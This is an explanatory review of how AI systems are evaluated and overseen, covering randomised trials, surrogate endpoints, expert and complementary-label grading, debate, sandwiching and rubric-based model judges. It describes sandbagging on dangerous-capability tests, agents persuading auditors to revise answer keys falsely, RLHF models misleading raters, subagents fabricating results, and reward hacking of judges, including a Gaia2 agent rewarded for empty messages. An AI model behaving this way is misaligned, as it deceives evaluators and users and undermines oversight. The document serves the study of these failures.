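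Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a small act, and people who sign up for online studies may be unusually willing to read long messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. Effects on opinions lasted longer but shrank. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

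A donation is a real outcome, but a charity should care about others too. In the opinion studies, false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. If a developer trained a model on the money it raised, that reward would not discourage the model from lying to donors.

### Developers' hours and developers' impressions

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study for METR, tested how well programmers can judge how much AI helps them. Its 16 participants had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks they intended to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Randomising tasks instead of people meant each programmer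 worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between programmers could not distort the comparison.

The trial's measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so a value of −0.2 would mean that tasks took 20% less time. Before starting, the programmers predicted a saving of 24%. After finishing, they estimated that AI had saved them 20%. Over 246 tasks, the measured result was that AI made the work take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A plain ratio of the averages gives 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions, and the 19% corrects for this.

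The measured times were also self-reported, though the researchers could check some of them against screen recordings. The programmers were evidently good at estimating how long tasks would take, since their predictions correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They were wrong about the difference AI made, which requires comparing the time a task took with the time it would have taken otherwise. Outside experts did worse, predicting time savings of nearly 40%.

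This result applies to early-2025 tools and to people working on large projects they already knew well. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial that was meant to show whether newer tools had changed the result. It included 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group, and over 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

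METR considers these figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI cuts four of them to 24 minutes each but doesn't speed up the rest. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 13.6, a saving of 32%. If the programmer submits only the six tasks that AI can't speed up, the trial will find no saving. Randomly assigning the submitted tasks to be done with or without AI can't correct for the missing ones.

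METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving is likely to be larger than the estimates, but can't say by how much. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR gives reasons to doubt reported gains that large. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between impressions and measurements, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

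### More code and few more releases

A *surrogate endpoint* is a proxy that a trial measures in place of the outcome of interest. Medical trials, for example, may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. In software, counting how much code people write is easier than finding out whether anyone benefits from it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They looked at several stages of production, including *commits* (saved sets of changes), *pull requests* (requests for a project to accept changes) and *releases* (versions packaged for users). The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after programmers adopted each kind of tool.

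| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding the effects of all the tools gives about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The 180% includes commits by agents that work on their own, which can't publish releases. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 140%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

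Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, rather than assigning tools at random. People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, so the team ran the same analysis on tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting effect of 23%. Busy periods might explain some of the 109%, but probably not most of it.

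The team suggests that the gains shrink because people still have to review, test and publish the code. They describe each stage as combining the output of the stage before with human effort, and they estimate that the one can hardly replace the other. If X is the previous stage's output relative to its level before AI, and human effort stays the same, a standard model with their estimates gives the next stage's output as

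(0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The formula never exceeds 1.59, however large X grows, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. Applying the formula five times to autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code predicts 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. The team chose the two numbers to fit these data, so the match does not independently confirm the model. The model predicts too small an increase for agents, perhaps because agents also help with later stages.

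Even a release is only a surrogate measure if the aim is software that people use. New apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads on the Android and Chrome stores did not rise either. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's summary from MIT's business school, presents this as a sign that the extra apps largely have few or no users. The underlying paper does not settle whether the new apps are poor or people have too little attention to find them. The study also had no control group of app stores without AI, and its figures exclude software that companies build for their own use.

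Randomising a trial does not make its endpoint a good surrogate for the outcome of interest. A randomised trial of coding tools with commits as its endpoint would give a sound estimate of the effect on commits, but that estimate might mislead anyone who cared about releases. A surrogate is useful only if the intervention's effect on it predicts the effect on the outcome. It isn't enough that programmers with more commits usually publish more releases, because an intervention that raises commits may not raise releases (causal Goodhart).

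A surrogate can fail like this without anyone gaming it. Gaming would start if a company paid its programmers per commit, or trained an agent to maximise commits, because the programmers or the agent could then split the same work into smaller commits. Demirer and colleagues saw no sign of splitting, since lines per commit did not fall. Becker and colleagues guarded against splitting by having programmers define their tasks before the coin flip.

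### Cost and delay

The labelled recordings in the first METR trial covered 143 hours, or 29% of the programmers' working time. At $150 an hour, pay alone for the whole trial would have come to about $74,000, and the trial produced one estimate with a wide interval. In the biology trial, participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total, and the team also needed a laboratory, supplies and staff. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers £140 an hour.

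Trials are too slow and expensive to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, but developers can use them to check a cheaper measure. For example, they could test whether models that score higher on written biology tests also help novices more in the laboratory. This would take several trials, since each one normally produces a single result for one set of tools.

A trial's results may be out of date by the time they are published. The biology trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out the following February. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released during the trial, and participants could use them from then on, so the treatment changed partway through. The models it tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case for the most advanced models.

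Evaluators can get more information from the same trial by measuring partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the language-model group completed 21 of them. Partial progress is another surrogate, though, since someone who gets further may still fail the task. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments for its next studies, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

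Cost, small samples and delay cause ordinary error rather than gaming. Unrepresentative participants usually cause ordinary error too. The novices in Boston, for example, were paid volunteers, whereas someone who wanted to make a weapon might be more determined and choose better helpers. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would not correct this bias.

### Selective reporting

Researchers can game a trial even when the AI system doesn't. If they measure many outcomes and publish the most flattering one, they are selecting for a high score, much like an evaluator who keeps the best of a hundred noisy outputs. They may not do this deliberately, because they can convince themselves that the analysis with the clearest result was the right one.

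In safety tests, the flattering result is often that AI made no difference, and a small trial is an easy way to get it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with as few successes as the internet group had, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for a much larger effect and reported the problem openly, but a company that wanted reassurance could run a trial this small and announce that it had found no significant effect. The confidence interval shows how large an effect such a trial failed to rule out.

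Preregistration makes selective reporting easier to catch, because anyone can compare the published analysis with the plan. Researchers can still change the plan. After the biology trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original threshold. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they learned who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour either group. The registered plan lets readers check whether they made any other changes.

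Even with a plan, researchers can choose a poor endpoint or recruit the wrong people. *Independent replication*, in which another team repeats the trial with its own participants, is a better check than a plan on chance results and on mistakes peculiar to one laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues found the AI ahead in all four of their studies, against several kinds of human opponent. But the same team ran every study, so a flaw in its methods could have affected them all.

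Replication is hard when the technology changes quickly. Repeating a trial with the original models tests whether the first result was right, but not whether it still holds. If a second team uses newer models and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or from an error in the first trial. METR's second trial had this problem because the tools, the pay and most of the participants had changed. A team with enough resources could randomly assign participants to the old or new models within the same trial.

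### When the tested system holds back

A model may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities can allow the developer to release the model with fewer restrictions. Sandbagging on such a test is still gaming, because the model is judged safe without being safe. A model could learn to do this if training rewarded low scores on such tests.

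Randomisation can't detect sandbagging. Suppose a model could double novices' success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, but gives vague advice whenever a request resembles a safety test. A trial would correctly find that the model's advice made no difference. Testing 10,000 people would make the estimate more precise, but no closer to the effect the model could have. Preregistration wouldn't help, because it only constrains the researchers, and a replication with the same model would probably get the same result.

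A model can also look weaker than it is for innocent reasons. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work to them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the participants' four hours of training in using the models may have been too short. If real novices would have the same trouble, a trial should include it. But to measure how much harm the model could help someone do, evaluators need to know what a skilled user could get out of it.

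The models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Nothing in the results suggests that they did so on purpose. But evaluators can't tell from a wrong sequence alone whether the model could have given the right one, so they need other evidence.

Evaluators could briefly train a copy of the model on a few correct answers. A handful of examples can't teach it much biology, so a large jump in its scores on other questions would suggest that it already had the ability. Evaluators could also repeat questions that participants asked during the trial, reworded as an ordinary student's request with no sign of a test. If the answers improved, the trial would have underestimated the model. If they didn't, the model might be unable to do better, or it might still have recognised the questions as a test.

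## Judgement by human experts

An expert can often judge a piece of AI work in hours or days, whereas a trial may take months. But some tasks require more knowledge than any one expert has. For example, a patient's symptoms might point to a disease of the heart, lungs, nerves or gut, and a cardiologist may only be able to rule out heart disease.

### Measuring accuracy from ruled-out answers

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show that an evaluator can estimate a model's accuracy using only *complementary labels*, each of which marks one answer option as wrong. Their method covers multiple-choice questions with K options and needs K specialists, each responsible for one option. For every question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A yes gives an ordinary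 label, and a no gives a complementary label.

Let A be the model's accuracy, and q the share of complementary labels that the model avoids, meaning that it did not choose the option the specialist ruled out. A correct model answer always avoids it. A wrong model answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of these, so it avoids the label with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

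q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true accuracy.

Suppose a model diagnoses 400 patients and there are four specialists. About 100 cases will reach the right specialist by chance, and the other 300 will get complementary labels, which each rule out one disease. If the model avoids the ruled-out disease in 270 of those 300, q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A model that guessed at random would avoid it 75% of the time, and the formula would correctly give 25%.

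Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary ones. The estimate of 70% has a standard deviation of about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 ordinary labels. To match the precision of ordinary labels, an evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels, or 3.9 times as many here. If the model is right in 72 of the 100 confirmed cases, weighting the two estimates by their precision gives 71% and reduces the standard deviation to 3.4 points.

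The specialists' mistakes also compound in the formula. If 2% of the exclusions rule out the true disease, the estimate in this example falls from 70% to about 66%. With 16 options instead of four, the same 2% would lower it to about 50%. Specialists need to be very reliable about their own fields, especially when there are many specialists.

The formula worked as expected in the experiments. Using the full answer key, Yin and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano, a small model, scored 77.97% on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Estimates from samples of 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0%, but with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Combining 300 ordinary labels with several times as many complementary ones gave 77.97%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries. Estimates from complementary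 labels alone had a standard deviation of over 16 points, although the model's accuracy was only about 20%.

No cardiologist or financial analyst took part in the experiments. The team made the complementary labels from known answers, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often real specialists rule out the correct answer.

The team also used the estimates to improve AI systems. Two existing search programs tried different combinations of prompts and model calls, guided by the estimated accuracy. On three benchmarks, the resulting systems beat several designed by hand. However, the team tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better, which biases the results somewhat in the method's favour. Because the measure is so noisy, searching for high scores also favours systems that scored well by luck, as in the best-of-a-hundred example.

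The method requires questions with a fixed list of answers that match the experts' fields. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can take this form. When a large service fails, for instance, the engineers for each component can say whether it is at fault. The quality of an essay seems harder to divide up this way.

### Letting a model challenge the answer key

Experts also make mistakes in their own fields when checking an answer takes a lot of reading. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied research reports written by AI systems, in which one sentence may draw on several papers. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant fields. The students supplied the research questions, chose the reports they felt most confident about, and judged whether the literature supported selected claims. Among the 621 claims, the researchers hid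 143 whose answers they already knew.

The students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The team had planted an error in 120 of the 143 claims, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The result mainly shows that the students missed many planted errors. Their accuracy on ordinary claims, most of which were supported, could be quite different.

The team's remedy is *audit-then-score*, which treats the answer key as open to revision. An AI agent checks each claim and submits its own verdict, with evidence and reasons, if it disagrees with the key. An auditor, here the student, compares these with the reasons for the existing answer and changes the key if the agent's case is better. The agent is then scored against the revised key. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases,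 while an expert starting from scratch must also find the evidence.

The students went through three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger agent.

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of all expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

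In the first audit, the agent was right about 73% of the hidden claims, so the students and the agent did better together than either had done alone. Part of the gain may have come from the students rechecking claims they had already seen. The later rounds took much less work than the first, because fewer claims were in dispute and the students already knew the reports. Building the whole benchmark, which includes another 323 claims, took more than 400 hours of expert work.

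### Whether a persuasive model could capture the key

If an agent persuades an auditor to make a false revision to the answer key, the agent's error becomes part of the key and is scored as correct. Anyone who later uses that key will mark the right answer as wrong.

The first audit suggests how easily this might happen. On 23 hidden claims, the student was right at first and the agent was wrong. The students kept their answer on 19 and gave way on 4, or about 17%. On another 40, the student was wrong at first and the agent was right, and the students accepted the correction on 32, or 80%. Both were wrong on another 16 claims, and none of these were corrected.

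An unscrupulous agent could dispute every answer, right or wrong. At the rates above, if it did this to a key with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, it would spoil about 14 right answers and repair 16 wrong ones, so the key would improve only from 80% to about 82% correct. If better rhetoric doubled the rate at which the agent misled the students, it would spoil about 28 right answers, and the key would fall to about 68% correct. The large gains in the experiment depended on agents that were mostly right when they objected.

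The agents in the study were ordinary fact-checkers, not trained to win disputes. A developer who rewarded an agent for each accepted revision would put optimisation pressure on the auditor's judgement. In the opinion studies in the previous section, listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. An auditor is better placed, with more time and sources to check, but the 17% came from agents that were not trying to mislead.

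As safeguards, Huang and colleagues keep every version of the key and plan a fresh expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. They also keep testing the key on the hidden claims, which would expose an agent that misled auditors indiscriminately. But most hidden claims contain planted errors, and the rest are narrow statements with a clear citation. An agent could be honest about claims like these and still steer auditors toward its own answers on disputed questions. Requiring a second auditor, an AI agent, to approve each revision raised accuracy slightly in the second audit and lowered it slightly in the third.

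### Training on approval

Models could also become persuasive without anyone intending it, if training rewards answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long texts and to solve programming problems. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing these raters but no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

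Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding models only for correct answers. In programming, raters then became more confident and better at judging how far to trust the programs. On the reading questions, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. This uncertainty is inconvenient, but unsure raters can ask for another check, which they wouldn't do if they were confidently wrong.

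Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They concede they have only partial evidence that the corrections overturn the findings, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

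The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much approval training misleads people. The claim that it can mislead them is better supported, because it follows from rewarding approval when raters make predictable mistakes. OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025, described in the first section, probably showed this effect in a public product, although that case involved flattery and gives no measure of how many wrong answers people accepted.

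### Sandwiching

When a model can both help people judge its work and mislead them, evaluators need to find out which effect is larger. Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task that experts can grade and non-experts can't, and a model that knows more about the task than the non-experts but less than the experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model or to judge its work, without contact with the experts. The experts then grade the result. If the non-experts come close to what the experts would have concluded, the method of assistance has worked.

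In a test on medical advice, for example, people without medical training could question a model about a set of cases, ask it to criticise its own diagnoses, and settle on an answer. Doctors who took no part in these conversations would then mark the answers. The experiment also needs control groups, because people may do well simply by copying a good model. Assistance is useful for oversight only if people can also catch the model's errors.

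In an early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model while they answered exam questions and questions about a long text they had little time to read. People using the model did substantially better than either people or the model alone. The first audit in *DeepFact*, which used the hidden answers in place of expert grades, had a similar outcome. However, the code-review experiment that Leike described showed no clear benefit from a model's criticisms.

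Sandwiching requires experts who can grade the answers, but its purpose is to find methods for tasks where they can't. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that success will carry over indefinitely. He calls it an open question how far AI assistance can go, and thinks it would be hard to help an average online worker evaluate new research in string theory. He is more hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, because the judge then doesn't have to rely on argument alone.

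### Debate before a human judge

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Developers can also train the systems by rewarding the winner. Proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to attack. A judge who could not find the flaw in a proof alone may recognise it once the opposing system points to the faulty line. Debate thus tries to make the systems' persuasiveness useful to the judge, since each has a reason to expose the other's tricks.

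Results with human judges depend on the set-up. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, two models that had read a story argued over a question about it before human judges who could not read the story. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also tended to help judges find the truth. But Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that human-written arguments for two competing answers did not help people answer hard reading questions, even with a round of rebuttals.

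The comparison with 60% makes debate look better than it should, because the debates also gave the judges information about the story. Khan's debaters could quote from it, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that didn't depend on trusting either side. Many disputes have no such text to quote. Debate also offers little protection when both systems share a mistake, or when the truth takes much longer to explain than the falsehood. Khan's debaters were much weaker than the model that outperformed champion debaters in 2026, and it isn't clear that the same judges could pick the right answer in a debate between two models of that strength. Researchers have also run debates with models as judges, which cost less but raise other problems.

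### Questions whose answers are not yet public

The opposite approach is to find the few people who know more about a question than the system can look up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) did this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent each paper's central research question and asked it to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

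One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments, and internet access.

Both authors rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed broken equipment set-ups and run hundreds of experiments without human help. Their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and neither started over when its approach failed. On the data question, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such detector could work, a conclusion the author called "a huge leap". The agents left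 more than half of their model budget unspent.

Secrecy helps because the agent can't find the answer online or recall it from training, as models recalled the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. After months of work, the authors also know the question unusually well, including which easy approaches fail. Ordinary conference reviewers may spend only a few hours on a paper, and their verdicts vary widely. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones, which is another way of keeping the best of many noisy scores.

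Kirgis and colleagues graded only the finished papers, so the agents could not optimise against their judgement either. The agents could revise their drafts against several AI reviewers, one of which was much more lenient than the rest. Both agents cited that reviewer's favourable verdict on early drafts in their final reports. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of hidden or invented results in the finished papers. Subagents, to which the main agents delegated work, made up or misrepresented a result five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

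Two rejections are very weak evidence about how often such agents fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper for half of all such questions would still fail both times in a quarter of pairs. Two rejections don't rule out even a 77% success rate at the usual 5% level. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right for each paper, the chance of two rejections was about even.

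The grades could be biased as well. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews so that other experts can judge for themselves. They also repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they report no grade from the author for that run. A stronger test would mix AI and human papers on the same questions, hide who wrote them, and use graders from outside the study.

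Even then, shadow evaluations would remain rare, because each one takes days of an expert's time and its question loses much of its value once the original paper is public, as one of these two papers already is. Developers could not collect thousands of such grades to train a model, but they could use a few to check whether a judge that requires less expert time gives similar verdicts.

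## Judgement by AI models and rubrics

Expert grading is too slow and expensive for most training, so developers often use another language model to grade work that no program can check. This *model judge* can grade an essay or a medical answer in seconds, and the developer can change its criteria by rewriting its instructions. But a model trained on these grades can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

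### From a prompt to a score

The judges that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied are typical. The judge receives a user's question, a response, and a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria written for that question. For each criterion it returns a short explanation and a verdict of met or not met. A program then turns the verdicts into a score. If criterion k has weight w(k), and g(k) is 1 when the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise, the score is

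Σ w(k) g(k) / Σ w(k).

This version assumes that every criterion describes something good. If a criterion describes a fault, such as a false claim, the response earns the points when the judge finds that the fault is absent.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a rubric adds up points across criteria, a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for listing possible causes, 2 for plain language and 2 for suggesting a follow-up visit. A response that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 7 of the 12 points, the same as one that only says, in plain language, to call an ambulance. One alternative is to group criteria and give points for a group only if the response meets all of them.

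### Agreement before training

Researchers often choose a judge by comparing its verdicts on a sample of responses with those of people or stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues used answers from a model before they trained it, and took the majority verdict of three leading models as the standard. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap judge, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, which is larger and costs much more to run, agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

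GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83% of the medical criteria. It gave credit that the majority withheld on 10.3% of them, and withheld credit that the majority gave on 6.8%. The agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because most criteria in such a sample are not met and rejecting those is easy. If 25 of every 100 criteria were really met, a judge that rejected everything would agree 75% of the time. GPT-4o-mini would credit about 28, and about 10 of those credits would be wrong. The share of wrong credits matters more than overall agreement because training reinforces whatever earns credit.

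The sample also contains only answers the model wrote before training, and training can lead it to write kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the sample.

The problem was even harder to see in the judges' agreement with human experts. The team measured this on about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both. A developer might reasonably have chosen the cheaper judge based on those scores.

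### A weak and a strong judge in training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in four runs, one for each combination of field and judge. The other training settings were the same. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 was not used in training. Every 25 steps, it graded the model's answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics.

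For each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, it had credited wrongly. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Field | Wrong share of new credits, weak judge | Wrong share of new credits, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
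| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training score rose steeply in both fields while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Under the strong judge, the two scores rose together.

The team also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The weakly judged model's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives the figure as a quarter. The strongly judged model reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The score given by the weak judge peaked at or near the end of training, so someone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

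Larger models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Under the weak medical judge, the share of new credits that were wrong also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. But each setting had only one training run, so the experiment can't show how much the results vary by chance.

The strong judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as the weak one, but both made the same kinds of errors. Across all four runs, 36% of the errors came from accepting a criterion with several parts when the response covered only some of them. Another 35% came from crediting something the response had left unstated, such as the reason for a treatment it recommended. In the remaining 29%, the response was on roughly the right topic but did not make the required point.

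Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's errors instead. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the expert labels give little reason to trust the panel over the judge when they disagree. The evidence against the weak judge is firmer because HealthBench also showed a decline, although another model, GPT-4.1, did the grading there.

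Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team also looked for a cheaper warning. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, provided that the rubric describes a good answer.

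### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained under the strong medical judge. The panel of AI judges favoured the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% when comparing the answers without it.

Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower for accuracy, relevance and conciseness. Its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89 out of 7, and its answers nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Adding material was therefore the easiest way to gain points.

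The rubric-free comparison also had built-in preferences. The panel had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. A panel with different instructions might have penalized the length less. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

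Developers could repair rubrics before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes, or change them during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model has no fixed checklist to exploit. But this can't penalise a fault that none of the criteria mention, so someone still has to notice the fault and add it to the rubric.

### Planting a known bias

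In the panel experiment nobody knew for certain which credits were wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a bias of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the reward

ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, a rigid format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the model began to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

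Wang and colleagues tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for a total of eight runs. Hacking appeared in six of them, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did not appear with the blessing phrases on the instruction tasks or with the rigid format on the health questions. They suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the model to discover them in the time available.

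Hacking began sooner when the exploited feature was already more strongly associated with good answers. In the first 60 steps on health questions, the odds of a blessing phrase were about the same in good and poor answers, and hacking began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were only 0.57 times as high in good answers as in poor ones, and hacking began at step 460. This may be because rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever usually comes with them. The evidence comes from six runs with one small model.

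The hacking also reduced performance. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

In both experiments, the judge's score rose while the quality of the work stalled or fell, but the timing differed. With GPT-4o-mini, many of the new credits were wrong from the first checkpoint. With a planted bias, a judge could appear reliable for over 400 steps before the model began to exploit the bias, so a short trial run can't establish that a judge will be reliable in a long one. The planted biases are less realistic, because a bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is large and real judges have many overlapping biases. The "clean" score also came from a model, which presumably had its own biases.

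### A judge that accepted empty messages

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a model judge that failed during training, though nobody had designed the training to make it fail. The benchmark places AI agents in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Whenever an agent takes an action that changes something, the verifier compares that action with a reference solution. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a model judge checks whether free text has the right meaning.

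When the team used an early version of this verifier as a training reward, an agent learned to exploit the model judge in search tasks, where the only action to check is the agent's final message to the user. The agent wrote messages that contained no useful information but that the judge accepted as correct. Adding a second, task-independent check of the message's style stopped this in later experiments.

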